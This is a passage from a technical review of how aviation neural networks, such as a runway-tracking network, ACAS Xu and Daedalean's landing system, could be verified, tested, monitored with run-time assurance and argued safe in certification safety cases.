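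Researchers have also tried to derive bounds on a network's accuracy from its training data and complexity. These bounds can help explain why a network generalises, but the classical versions are usually not useful for large networks. Balduzzi and colleagues cite a newer result for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that guaranteed an accuracy of only a little over 5% for a model that scored 65%. They recommend relying on large test sets to measure accuracy.

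Their own worked example shows how easily a bound can overstate a network's reliability. They calculated limits on the average and spread of the network's errors that would hold with a probability above 99.99999%. But they treated results from their validation data as if they came from a million test images, which they admit is optimistic. (Collecting that many would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, and 20 people would need about six weeks to label them.) They also left out one runway because the network's errors there were clearly biased, probably for lack of training data, so the result is a weak guarantee for new runways. Finally, the calculation assumes the errors follow a bell curve, but the measured errors departed from it mainly at the extremes, where the dangerous ones are.

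The MLEAP project tested ways of assessing data and also studied generalisation guarantees. EASA (2024) reports that the team identified and assessed some methods and tools, but its announcement does not name a bound that would satisfy LM-04. For now, an applicant would do best to give a separate bound for each condition in the operational design domain (ODD) and to count independent landings instead of images.

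### Proving properties of the ACAS Xu networks

Formal verification covers every input in a chosen region, including inputs no tester would think to try. Its best-known use in aviation is on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a lot of memory for avionics hardware. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes and takes five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The choice of network depends on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

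Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks. For a head-on encounter, the procedure goes like this:

1. Define the region of inputs. The other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying almost directly towards this one, and both are doing at least 960 feet a second.
2. State the property: "clear of conflict" must not get the best score.
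3. Turn the property round, and ask for an input in the region where "clear of conflict" does get the best score.
4. Write the network as equations. Each weighted sum is an ordinary linear equation. Each ReLU adds a choice between zero and the sum.
5. Search for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample, an actual input on which the network breaks the rule. If the solver shows that no solution exists, it has proved the property for the whole region.

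The last step is hard because there are too many combinations of ReLU choices to try one by one. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems. It lets the ReLU equations be temporarily wrong, repairs them one at a time, and splits the problem into two cases only when the repairs keep failing.

Newer verifiers rely more on bounds. For example, a toy network might take one input, *x*, between −1 and 1, and output the sum of two nodes, ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*). Neither node can exceed 1, so a quick calculation limits the output to 2, which is too loose to prove that the output never exceeds 1. If the verifier handles positive and negative *x* separately, one node is zero in each case, so the bound falls to 1 and the proof succeeds.

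Reluplex proved the head-on property for all 42 networks tested, taking nearly eight hours in total, but it ran out of time on some other checks. It also found that 35 of 36 networks broke the rule that they should never rate "clear of conflict" as the worst choice when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. A network that had just advised a weak left turn was supposed to repeat that advice or advise "clear of conflict", but Reluplex found an input for which it did neither.

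Verifiers have since become much faster. Tools such as α,β-CROWN, which has repeatedly won the field's annual competition, solve most of the ACAS Xu problems in seconds. They can easily check a network with a few inputs and a few hundred nodes. They can also check some image networks with millions of weights, though usually only for very small changes to one picture at a time.

### What a proof leaves out

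The proof of the head-on property soundly shows that the networks give the right kind of advice throughout the region it covers, but advice given that late is nearly useless. Two aircraft 1,800 feet apart and closing at more than 1,900 feet a second will meet in less than a second. Even if the aircraft receiving the advice immediately began a turn of 3° a second, it would move sideways by only about 22 feet before they met. To show that the system prevents collisions, an engineer would have to prove something about the advice it gives much earlier, and about how the aircraft then moves.

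People have to write the property that a verifier checks, and they can make the same mistakes as in any other requirement. A network proven to match its lookup table would also reproduce any bad advice in the table. Hazard analysis helps because each unsafe control action it identifies already describes a situation and a command that must not occur in it.

For networks that use cameras, the property to be proved is hard even to state, because nobody can define a wet runway at dusk as a range of pixel values. Engineers usually settle for proving that small changes to particular pictures have little effect on the output. For the runway network, they might prove that changing the brightness of each pixel by up to 2% never moves the distance estimate by more than a metre. This should be easy to verify, since the network has only 32 hidden nodes. But the proof would cover only tiny variations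 on one picture, and glare can change a picture completely. The network could also pass the check if its original estimate was 20 metres out, as long as the estimates for the altered pictures stayed within a metre of it.

A proof about a trained network doesn't cover the camera, the flight controls or the pilot. It may not cover the real arithmetic either, since a verifier can use exact numbers while the onboard computer rounds them. Agogino and colleagues include formal methods in the evidence they consider necessary for learned components, but they leave open how much evidence is enough for a function of a given criticality.

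### Flight tests of a neural landing system

Daedalean and the FAA flew a neural-network landing system in Florida on 31 March 2021. Balduzzi and colleagues, who worked for Daedalean, wrote the account of the flight. The FAA published it, but it is not FAA policy.

Unlike the runway alignment system, which works after touchdown, this one guides the pilot of a small aircraft down to the runway. Its operating limits cover distances from 2 nautical miles to 0.3, in daylight, with visibility of at least 4 km and the sun more than 5° above the horizon. It works in stages:

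- A camera under the right wing of a Cessna 182 takes 12-megapixel pictures at six a second.
- One neural network finds runways in the picture, and conventional software tracks them.
- A second network receives a crop of 128 by 128 pixels and estimates six numbers that describe the runway's shape, such as the angle between its sides.
- Conventional software calculates the aircraft's position and attitude from those numbers and the runway's width, which it takes from a database. Without the width, a small runway nearby would look the same as a large one far away.
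- A Kalman filter smooths the result by combining each new estimate with a prediction based on the aircraft's motion.

The display draws the estimated runway edges over the camera picture, so the pilot can check the estimated position by eye. If the lines fit the runway and the database is right, the position is right too, whatever happened inside the network.

FAA staff watched from on board. The summary reports eighteen approaches over two flights, although the appendix lists plots for twenty. The training data included some of the runways but not two at Vero Beach.

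| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary approach to a familiar runway, clear weather | Guidance began at 1.9 nautical miles and mostly stayed within 0.3° of GPS |
| Sharp turns on the way down | The system lost the runway for a few seconds, because its slow computer could search for runways only every 1.4 seconds |
| Four approaches to Vero Beach 12L, an unfamiliar runway | Two went well; on the other two, the system saw several runways, including a parallel one, and gave no guidance |
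| Three approaches to Vero Beach 12R, also unfamiliar, with severe glare | All went well, but on the first the system slightly underestimated distance and height because the runway width in the database was slightly wrong |
| Seven approaches to Sebastian 23 around sunset | Guidance began later as the light faded, though always beyond 1 nautical mile |
| Final landing in low light, outside the operating limits | The system did not find the runway |

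Between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges, which looked like a runway with its two ends. FAA pilots said that in the evening it failed to detect a runway they could see.

The company's press release, AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* (2022), emphasises that the system spotted an unfamiliar runway from almost 5 km away. That is encouraging, but the two approaches on which the system gave no guidance seem at least as informative. Giving none was the safe response to a confusing view and is a nuisance for a pilot in good weather, but it could be disastrous in an aircraft with no pilot.

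These flights provide little evidence about failure rates. If the aircraft flew its approaches at about 70 knots, all eighteen would add up to 26 minutes inside the operating limits. Daedalean assigned the guidance function DAL C when it advises a pilot, and demonstrating the corresponding rate of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour would take 300,000 failure-free hours. Even if all eighteen approaches had been perfect, the true failure rate could have been as high as about one approach in seven. The team also had not finished the protection that rejects unfamiliar images, and they judged accuracy against GPS, which they assumed could itself be 10 metres out.

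The flights were much better at revealing kinds of failure. Engineers are unlikely to list a river with two bridges as a test condition, and testing the network alone would not reveal a wrong runway width. They can add both to the hazard analysis and test for them.

To estimate performance without flying thousands of approaches, Daedalean proposed simulating them, adding random errors like those measured on the network, and running the results through the filter. This needs no new pictures, so it costs almost nothing. But the basic version draws a new error for each frame, whereas real errors last for seconds. Averaging 18 errors shrinks them by a factor of about four if they are independent, but not at all if they are identical. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest modelling the correlation or using a filter designed for it.

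### The FAA's six characteristics

The FAA has told industry that it wants evidence about the finished model as well as the process that produced it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report six characteristics that the agency described in technical meetings. Applicants would turn each one into requirements for their own system and show that the deployed system meets them. The last column lists tests that would suit the runway network.

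| Characteristic | What it measures | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the modelling data | Compare estimates with labels, separately for each lighting condition |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the ODD (intended behaviour) and outside it (unintended behaviour) | Test or prove each requirement inside the ODD, then try snow, closed runways and a dirty lens |
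| Expected error | The statistical error when the model makes predictions | Measure errors on new, independent landings and calculate a bound |
| Level of confidence | How good the output calculation is, as a statistical figure | Check whether the stated uncertainty matches the actual errors |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly | Alter the brightness, angle or sharpness of an image, and prove limits around selected images |
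| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover the valid inputs | Divide the ODD into boxes and count the empty ones |

Daedalean ran some of the less familiar tests. To test confidence, the team divided each error by the uncertainty that the networks had predicted for it. If the predictions were right, the results would have a standard deviation of 1. On the validation data it was between 0.5 and 0.7, so the networks overestimated their uncertainty, which is safer than underestimating it. To test completeness, the team divided the range of aircraft positions into 1,000 boxes and found data in about 700. Most of the empty boxes were positions too dangerous to fly in just to collect images, so the team would need altered or simulated images to fill them.

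The definition of intended behaviour could mislead because it includes any output the network produces for an input inside the operational design domain (ODD). Turning towards an oncoming aircraft in perfect weather would count as intended. An applicant should write separate requirements for outputs that must never occur, whether the input is inside or outside the ODD.

A network that reproduced wrong labels exactly would get a perfect precision score, so engineers would need to check the labels against a separate measurement of the aircraft's position.

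## Monitors, backups and human oversight in operation

An applicant who can't show that the runway network is almost never wrong can instead design the aircraft so that the network's mistakes do no harm. Engineers call this approach run-time assurance. Simpler components monitor the landing and take control away from the network if necessary. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes run-time assurance as the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced control systems, until engineers can prove the properties of neural networks that control aircraft.

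### The simplex architecture

In the simplex architecture, a controller that performs well but is too complex to verify runs in parallel with a simple one that engineers have built and verified conservatively. A monitor tracks the aircraft's state, and the complex controller stays in charge as long as the simple one could still recover from that state. When the aircraft reaches the limit of what the simple controller can recover from, a switch hands control to it. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example of the same idea, since its main controller runs alongside a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747.

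The backup can perform much worse than the controller it replaces. For the runway system, it could brake hard and use gyroscopes to hold the runway's charted heading. That would leave the aircraft stopped on an active runway, which is a bad outcome for a normal landing but much better than running off the runway at speed.

Researchers have changed the basic design in several ways. In the traditional version, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a design that lets control return to the neural network. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a filter that replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one.

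*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup in advance. The method checks the backup's plans during operation, so the system can always fall back on a plan that has passed. In a case study of groups of F-16 aircraft, neural networks provably prevented collisions even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands. Such a proof depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

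### What ASTM F3269 requires

The standards body ASTM International turned run-time assurance into an aviation standard, F3269, first published in 2017. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) is the current version. Its committee wrote it for unmanned aircraft, though it may also suit parts of crewed ones. It calls the unproven component the complex function and surrounds it with four others:

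- The input manager checks incoming data for impossible values and for consistency with other measurements.
- The safety monitor looks for signs that the aircraft is about to leave a safe state.
- The recovery function is the backup.
- The switch passes on exactly one source of commands at a time.

Engineers must develop these four components to the level of assurance that the safety assessment calls for. A DAL A requirement would then apply to conventional components, whose requirements and code an inspector can trace. If the network misbehaves on one landing in 1,000, the monitor, switch and backup together may fail no more than once in a million times they are needed, so that the probability of both failures is at most 10⁻⁹ per landing. Engineers can support a figure like that for hardware with measured failure rates.

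The multiplication assumes that whatever causes the network to make errors does not also weaken the backup. A wet runway could do both by spreading glare across the image and reducing tyre grip.

ASTM also requires designers to work out the system's coverage, which consists of the conditions in which both a monitor and a recovery function work:

$$D_{\text{covered}} = D_{\text{monitor}} \cap D_{\text{recovery}}$$

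If the runway monitor needs a radio landing beam and the backup needs a dry surface, together they cover only landings on dry runways with a beam, so the airline could not use the system for any other landing.

### Where the monitor has to trip

The standard distinguishes the predefined bounds from the trigger threshold. The bounds are the limits of safe operation, and the system has failed if the aircraft crosses them. The threshold is set inside the bounds so that the backup activates early enough to keep the aircraft from crossing them. Designers have to allow time for the whole sequence, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

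The earlier glare example gives enough numbers to try this. The aircraft rolls at 50 metres per second and can move 18.5 metres sideways before its outer wheels reach the edge. Suppose the system never points the aircraft more than 5° off the centreline, the nose can swing back at 3° per second, and the brakes decelerate it at 3 metres per second squared. The calculation ignores crosswind.

| What uses up the 18.5 metres | Automatic backup | Pilot as backup |
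|---|---|---|
| Detecting the problem and taking over | 2.2 m (0.5 s) | 13.1 m (3 s) |
| Turning the nose back by 5° | 3.6 m | 3.6 m |
| Rolling to a stop with the heading 0.5° wrong | 3.6 m | None, because the pilot steers by sight |
| Total | 9.4 m | 16.7 m |
| Furthest the aircraft can be from the centreline when the monitor trips | 9.1 m | 1.8 m |

An automatic backup can tolerate the small deviations that occur in normal steering. A monitor that relied on the pilot would have to sound an alarm whenever the aircraft was 2 metres off the line, which could happen on many good landings. ASTM advises designers to set an acceptable false-alarm rate and to prevent "chattering", or rapid switching between the network and the backup. Designers could prevent chattering by activating the backup at 9 metres and returning control to the network only when the aircraft is within 3 metres of the line.

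This monitor needs its own trustworthy measurement of position. The source can be much too coarse to replace the network, because the monitor only has to detect that the aircraft is about 9 metres off the centreline. However, the larger the error in that source, the closer to the centreline the threshold has to be set.

### Evidence from aircraft

The best evidence that this kind of protection works in service comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on US Air Force F-16s. It monitors the aircraft's path relative to the ground. If a crash is imminent, an autopilot takes over, flies a recovery manoeuvre and returns control once the path is clear. The Air Force began fitting it in 2014 and has credited it with saving more than ten pilots. ASTM's first worked example is also ground-collision avoidance. It treats the human pilot as the complex function, because a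 pilot can become disoriented or lose consciousness.

Auto GCAS contains no neural network, so this record supports the architecture but does not show how well anyone can confine a learned component. Its task is also easier than a runway monitor's would be, because an aircraft can nearly always avoid the ground by climbing, whereas an aircraft on a runway has only a few metres on either side.

Collins Aerospace tested the idea on a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, using Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. The demonstration followed the 2017 edition of F3269 and used several different monitors. When Collins simulated a defect in the network, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer concludes in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that the architecture can maintain safety despite defects in the network. The test is useful evidence that the parts work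 together, but because the defect was planted, it can't show how often the monitors would miss defects that arise naturally.

Ancel (2024) describes a NASA flight-test architecture for unmanned aircraft flying over cities. Its run-time assurance operates independently of the unassured autopilot, and either the system or a pilot can carry out a contingency plan.

### How much three networks help

The published runway system has no recovery function of this kind and relies mainly on three cameras and three networks. Paul and colleagues chose redundancy as a simple example of how the flight management system (FMS) might catch a wrong output, and they note that there are other ways. They also mention that the FMS would combine the camera estimates with data from other sensors, which they do not specify.

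Suppose each network is wrong on one landing in 1,000, so *p* is 10⁻³. If the errors are independent, at least two networks are wrong together on about 3*p*² of landings, or 3 in a million. Now suppose that a fraction β of each network's errors are shared by all three. The probability that at least two are wrong becomes roughly

$$\beta p + 3\left[(1-\beta)p\right]^2$$

| Share of errors in common (β) | At least two networks wrong, per landing | Improvement over one network |
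|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 333 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 250 times |
| 1 in 100 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 77 times |
| 1 in 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 times |
| All | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | None |

When a tenth of the errors are shared, the shared part alone is 10⁻⁴, and the independent errors hardly matter. For a one-hour flight with one landing, 10⁻⁴ is 100,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. Adding a fourth or fifth network would not reduce the shared part. Voting cannot improve on a single network by more than a factor of 1/β, so a big improvement requires reducing the overlap between the networks' errors.

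Networks trained on similar data are likely to share errors. If the training images include no standing water, none of the networks learns what it looks like. If the labels contain a mistake, they all learn the same wrong answer. Even with perfect data, they tend to pick up the same shortcuts, such as treating the brightest long line as the centreline, because that works on nearly every training image. The three cameras also record the same scene, so faded paint affects all three images.

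Paul and colleagues do not say whether the three networks would differ. Installing the same weights three times would protect against a broken camera or computer. The different viewpoints would help with a dirty lens or a shadow on one side, but much less with errors in recognising a centreline that all three networks had learned. Training the networks on data from different airports might reduce these shared errors, though developers would have to measure how often the networks were wrong at the same time. A sensor that works on a different principle, such as a radio beam receiver, should help more because glare does not affect it.

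### When the alarm stays silent

Assume that the FMS's ten-cycle alarm requires each estimate to differ from the other two by more than some tolerance, and that the aircraft is really on the centreline:

| Estimated offsets | Alarm | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 and 22 m left | No | A majority vote steers correctly |
| 22, 22 and 22 m left | No | The aircraft turns towards the right edge |
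| 22 m left, 5 m right and 13 m right | After ten cycles | The pilot, if there is one, gets a warning |
| As above, but two estimates match on every tenth cycle | No | The count restarts each time, and the FMS has no reliable majority |

The second row is the most dangerous because three networks that make the same error agree with each other, just as three correct networks would. Changing the voting rule would not help, because the estimates contain no sign of the error. A monitor with its own measurement of position would catch it.

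A simpler remedy for the last row is that the FMS could count disagreements over a period, such as seven cycles out of ten. The requirement also needs to state a tolerance. Three networks will almost never produce exactly the same number, so an FMS that treated every small difference as a disagreement would sound the alarm on every landing.

The requirement does not specify what the aircraft does after the alarm sounds. The alarm only alerts people, and nobody would hear it on an aircraft with no pilot.

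### Setting the input filter

The input filter protects the FMS by withholding images that look unfamiliar, but it also rejects some images that the network would have read correctly. Consider 10,000 landings with one camera, of which 100 would produce a misleading estimate if nothing stopped it. These numbers are invented to show the trade-off:

| Filter setting | Misleading landings rejected | Good landings rejected | Misleading estimates left | Landings without data |
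|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 50% | 0.1% | 50 | 60 |
| Strict | 95% | 5% | 5 | 590 |

The strict filter removes 90% of the remaining misleading estimates but loses the data on almost ten times as many landings. In the published hazard table, losing the data from all three subsystems is as catastrophic as a misleading correction. If the other two cameras failed in the same way on the same landings, the strict filter would raise catastrophic outcomes from 110 to 595.

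If a backup can brake the aircraft safely to a stop without camera data, the strict filter becomes clearly better, because the 590 losses are then only a nuisance. Engineers should therefore decide what the aircraft will do without the network before they tune the filter. More cameras help only if their images are unusable at different times, but low sun on a wet runway may make all three filters reject their images at once.

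Even a very strict filter can't catch a misreading of an image that looks familiar.

### EASA's levels and the human role

EASA sorts aviation AI into four levels by the relationship between the system and its user. The last column shows how each level applies to runway images.

| Level | Role of the AI | Runway example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information automatically, with no direct user interaction and no link to decisions | Sorting stored images by weather |
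| 1 | Helps a person obtain information, analyse it or decide | Displaying the offset while the pilot steers |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Steering while the pilot can override |
| 3 | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time | Steering with nobody able to override |

According to EASA, the person may be remote or absent at level 3. The levels describe who does what and do not measure severity, which the functional hazard assessment still has to establish. A level 1 display could be dangerous if a pilot followed it in fog. Paul and colleagues assume DAL A for both the level 2 and level 3 versions of their system.

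EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and tells authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. That role is often unrealistic for the level 2 runway system. One purpose of the system is to land the aircraft when the pilots are incapacitated, and nobody can use the override then.

A healthy pilot would still have very little time. In the glare example, swinging the nose back takes 1.7 seconds, but a three-second reaction leaves only 1.2 seconds before the aircraft reaches the edge, or 0.2 if the pilot waits a second for the alarm. The pilot might notice the turn before the alarm, but would already be busy with braking, reverse thrust, speed calls and the radio. Several simultaneous warnings can also greatly slow a response that designers expected to be immediate, as happened with the 737 MAX crews.

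Trust makes the problem worse. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. The participants were not trained pilots, so the exact figures may not apply in a cockpit, but the experiment shows that people using a reliable aid can miss things they would have caught without it.

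Pilots would get little practice at catching the runway system's mistakes. If it went wrong on one landing in 1,000, a pilot who made 200 landings a year with it would see a mistake about once every five years. Too many false alarms, by contrast, teach people to ignore or override a system even when it is right.

Skill loss is harder to establish. In an EASA survey covered in Airport Industry-News' *EASA releases research survey on AI ethics in aviation*, aviation professionals worried that their knowledge and abilities would decline if AI took over tasks, but the survey did not measure skill. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) measured it in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* by having 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by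 hand. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and noticing failed instruments, and supervising a learned component depends heavily on that kind of thinking.

An applicant can still give the pilot a useful role if the pilot has enough time. For instance, pilots could check before landing that the runway is within the operational design domain (ODD) and switch the system off if it isn't. During the roll, an automatic backup should act first. The experimental aircraft in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* has both a safety pilot who can take control at any time and a separate monitor that automatically switches to the pilot's commands if the aircraft breaks its safety limits.

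### After approval

A frozen network can perform worse over time because the images it receives change. An airport might resurface a runway or install brighter lights, or a mechanic might replace a camera and mount it at a slightly different angle. Engineers call such changes in the input "drift". EASA expects authorities to ask how an operator will detect drift, falling performance and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

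The airline needs a record of each landing that includes the raw and processed images, the three networks' estimates, the filter's decisions, the steering commands, any pilot override and the network version. Engineers can later compare the estimates with an accurate record of the aircraft's path. This reveals errors that all three networks share, which comparing the networks with one another would miss.

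Simple counts can provide an early warning. If the filter normally rejects images on 2% of landings, 500 landings should produce about ten rejections, and chance alone would produce 20 or more in only about one in 300 such batches. An airline that investigated at 20 would therefore have few false alarms. But if the rejection rate doubled, a single batch would reach 20 only about half the time, so the airline should also keep a running total.

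Rare errors are much harder to track. If dangerous estimates rose from one landing in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the next 500 landings would probably still contain none. Engineers therefore also need to track the size of ordinary errors. If the typical error in distance estimates at one airport grows from half a metre to a metre, the change is harmless by itself, but it gives engineers a reason to examine that runway before a large error occurs.

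Developers can respond to drift by collecting new images and retraining the network. EASA's draft rules would prevent safety-related systems from learning continuously in service, according to a statement quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Developers would therefore have to retrain the network on the ground and treat the retrained version as a design change.

In a change impact analysis of conventional software, engineers trace the altered code to the requirements it affects and retest those parts. But retraining a neural network may change every weight, and no weight corresponds to a particular requirement. Improving performance in one condition can also worsen it in another, as the published models' night and overcast scores showed. Developers who retrained the network for snow would therefore also have to retest it in conditions without snow, such as midday in July.

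The new impact analysis has to cover more than the network:

- The filter compares images with the training data, so new training data change what it should accept.
- Images from service that go into the training set can no longer serve as independent test data.
- The networks may share more errors than before, especially if all three receive the same new images.
- Proofs about the old weights do not apply to the new ones.
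- The monitor's threshold may depend on how the old network behaved.

According to ASTM, run-time assurance makes upgrades easier because the unproven component can change while the monitor and backup stay the same. This works only if the monitor's limits are still valid after the change. If a retrained network sometimes turned the aircraft by 8° instead of 5°, the automatic backup would use up 16.4 of the 18.5 metres, and the monitor would have to trip at about 2 metres from the centreline instead of 9. A fixed limit on the turn angle in the FMS would prevent this, because the worst case would no longer depend on the network.

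## Building the safety argument

By this stage, the developers of the runway system would have a hazard table, data records, test scores, perhaps a few proofs, and an analysis of the monitor. An assessor could accept all of these and still not know whether the aircraft will stay on the runway, because each result holds under its own conditions and somebody has to show that those conditions are compatible.

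In the run-time assurance example, multiplying the network's error rate by the failure rate of the monitor and backup gave 10⁻⁹ per landing. Even if tests support both rates, the real figure could be as high as 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times worse, if one in a hundred of the network's errors happens on a runway too wet for the backup to keep the aircraft straight. Multiplying the rates assumes that the network's errors are independent of failures in the monitor and backup, which neither set of tests established.

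Engineers write a safety case to bring such premises into the open. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. (An "assurance case" has the same form but can cover other qualities, such as security.) Nuclear and railway operators have long written safety cases, and AI companies have begun to. The main parts look like this for the runway system:

| Part | Role | Runway example |
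|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the reader should believe, and for what use | The aircraft stays on the runway during daytime landings at airports with a radio landing beam |
| Premise | Something that must be true for the claim to follow | The backup can stop the aircraft safely whenever the monitor trips |
| Evidence | Grounds for believing a premise | Braking tests on wet and dry runways |
| Assumption | Something the writers rely on but do not prove | Pilots switch the system off where there is no beam |
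| Reasoning | Why the premises together are enough | Any dangerous drift trips the monitor in time for the backup to act |

Agogino and colleagues define evidence as a product of the development work accompanied by verifiable statements of fact. By that definition, a spreadsheet of test scores becomes evidence only once someone writes down what it shows, such as "the distance error stayed below 8.5 metres on all 3,000 test landings".

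Many engineers draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes a reusable GSN pattern for a neural network in an automated parking system. The pattern's branches cover the data, the network's design and training, and the testing.

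### The Overarching Properties

A drawing of an argument does not tell anyone what the argument has to prove. The Overarching Properties, which grew out of a workshop the FAA sponsored in December 2015, are an attempt to settle that for aircraft products. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, defines three:

- **Intent:** the developers' record of what the product should do is correct and complete with respect to what the stakeholders want. That includes whatever the regulations and the safety assessment demand.
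- **Correctness:** the product does what the record calls for, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the record does not call for has no unacceptable impact, meaning no impact that compromises the safety assessment.

These are properties of the finished product, whereas DO-178C lists objectives for the people developing it. An applicant could still follow DO-178C to show that a product has the properties. The working group first tried to write criteria for judging whether a product has them, but European case studies completed in 2018 found deficiencies in those criteria. The group then turned to explicit arguments, and *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) is a guide to writing and judging them.

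Holloway acknowledges that the group has assumed, not demonstrated, that the three properties are enough. Since 2016, supporters have challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three and still should not fly. Nobody had done so by 2019, which he calls suggestive but not proof.

A product whose safety assessment missed a hazard seems to be a candidate counterexample, because the properties take the assessment as an input and innocuity defines harm by reference to it. Holloway could reply that such an assessment does not meet his definition, which calls for systematic identification of failure conditions. That reply would defend the properties, but it would move the hardest part of the work into the definition of a safety assessment.

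The properties are also very general. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) calls them too abstract to be a complete means of compliance until someone refines them. *From Skepticism to Understanding* lists "too abstract to be practical" among five misconceptions about the properties. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because both positions require someone to write the specific premises.

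### The premises for a neural network

Paul and colleagues wrote a set of premises for any component made up of an input filter and a trained network. They use the Overarching Properties only for that component. Engineers certify the cameras, the flight management system (FMS) and the autopilot by conventional means.

For intent, the requirements must be correct, complete and verifiable. The development data must suit the operating conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect samples, and nobody may use the network outside its intended scope. The published runway example would fail these criteria because its requirements omit the lateral distance and its images come from only one of the three camera positions. An assessor can find both problems before looking at any test scores.

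The correctness premises concern the training process, the qualification data, and the checks on both the trained model and the version on the aircraft. The runway requirement, that the network "shall compute the angle", also causes a problem because it makes no allowance for the occasional errors developers expect. Under a strict reading, one bad estimate on an ordinary image shows that the component lacks correctness. The developers would need to specify in the requirement how large an error is permitted and how often, and then argue, as part of the case for intent, that the aircraft can tolerate that many errors.

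Paul and colleagues say engineers must judge all three properties in the same context. Otherwise a team could establish intent for day and night landings, test only day landings, and claim to have shown all three properties.

### Testing the innocuity step

In ordinary software, engineers can look for code that no requirement calls for, such as an unused feature in a reused library, and show that it does no harm. A network has no separate parts to check in this way, so Paul and colleagues reason about failures instead:

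1. The safety assessment identifies every potential failure condition of the component.
2. Requirements on the component, or on the equipment downstream of it, mitigate every failure condition identified.
3. So no part of the component can have an unacceptable impact.

The logic is valid, but the conclusion depends on the word "every" in the first premise. If the assessment missed a failure condition, no requirement addresses it, and the conclusion no longer follows. Paul and colleagues concede in a footnote that such completeness is hard to prove mathematically for non-deterministic systems in the real world. They also describe their list of six failure conditions as not exhaustive, so by their own account the first premise is false for the published example.

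One way to rescue it is to describe failures more broadly. Paul and colleagues partly do this by counting any behaviour of the network that can contribute to a higher-level failure. An entry such as "the network gives a wrong estimate, for whatever reason" covers glare, odd shadows and causes nobody has thought of. The list is then much easier to complete, but the second premise becomes much harder to satisfy, because something downstream must now handle every wrong estimate, including three that agree. The FMS's ten-cycle alarm can't do that, but a monitor with its own measurement of position might.

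Developers can therefore choose between a long list of specific failures, which may have gaps, and a short general list, which needs a strong backup. The general list seems better for a neural network, because engineers can test a backup but can't test for entries missing from a list. However, the general list would not cover a system that estimates perfectly but switches itself on during take-off.

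Claims of mitigation also need checking. Paul and colleagues treat innocuity as shown once adequate downstream requirements exist, and leave conventional certification to confirm that the FMS meets them. This division of labour is sensible, but the innocuity argument alone does not show that the protection works. Their remedy for robustness failures is to add altered images to the training data, which does not show that the network will read such images correctly.

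Paul and colleagues provide only the form of an argument. They leave engineers to find evidence for each premise without prescribing a method, and they say that challenging questions remain before anyone can rigorously validate the arguments.

### AMLAS

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method from the University of York, gives developers more help with the evidence. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published the guidance in 2021. The method has six stages, each with activities to carry out, documents to produce and a GSN pattern to fill in. The runway examples here are illustrations.

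| Stage | What the developers must justify | Runway example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Which of the system's safety requirements fall on the learned component | Distance estimates good enough to keep the wheels on the runway |
| Safety requirements | How those translate into performance and robustness requirements for the model | Error below 8.5 metres, in rain as well as sunshine |
| Data management | That the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Images from all three cameras |
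| Model learning | The choice of model and how they trained it | Why four small layers are enough |
| Verification | That the model meets its requirements on data kept from its developers | New landings at other airports |
| Deployment | That the model still works safely inside the whole system | What the FMS does with a bad estimate |

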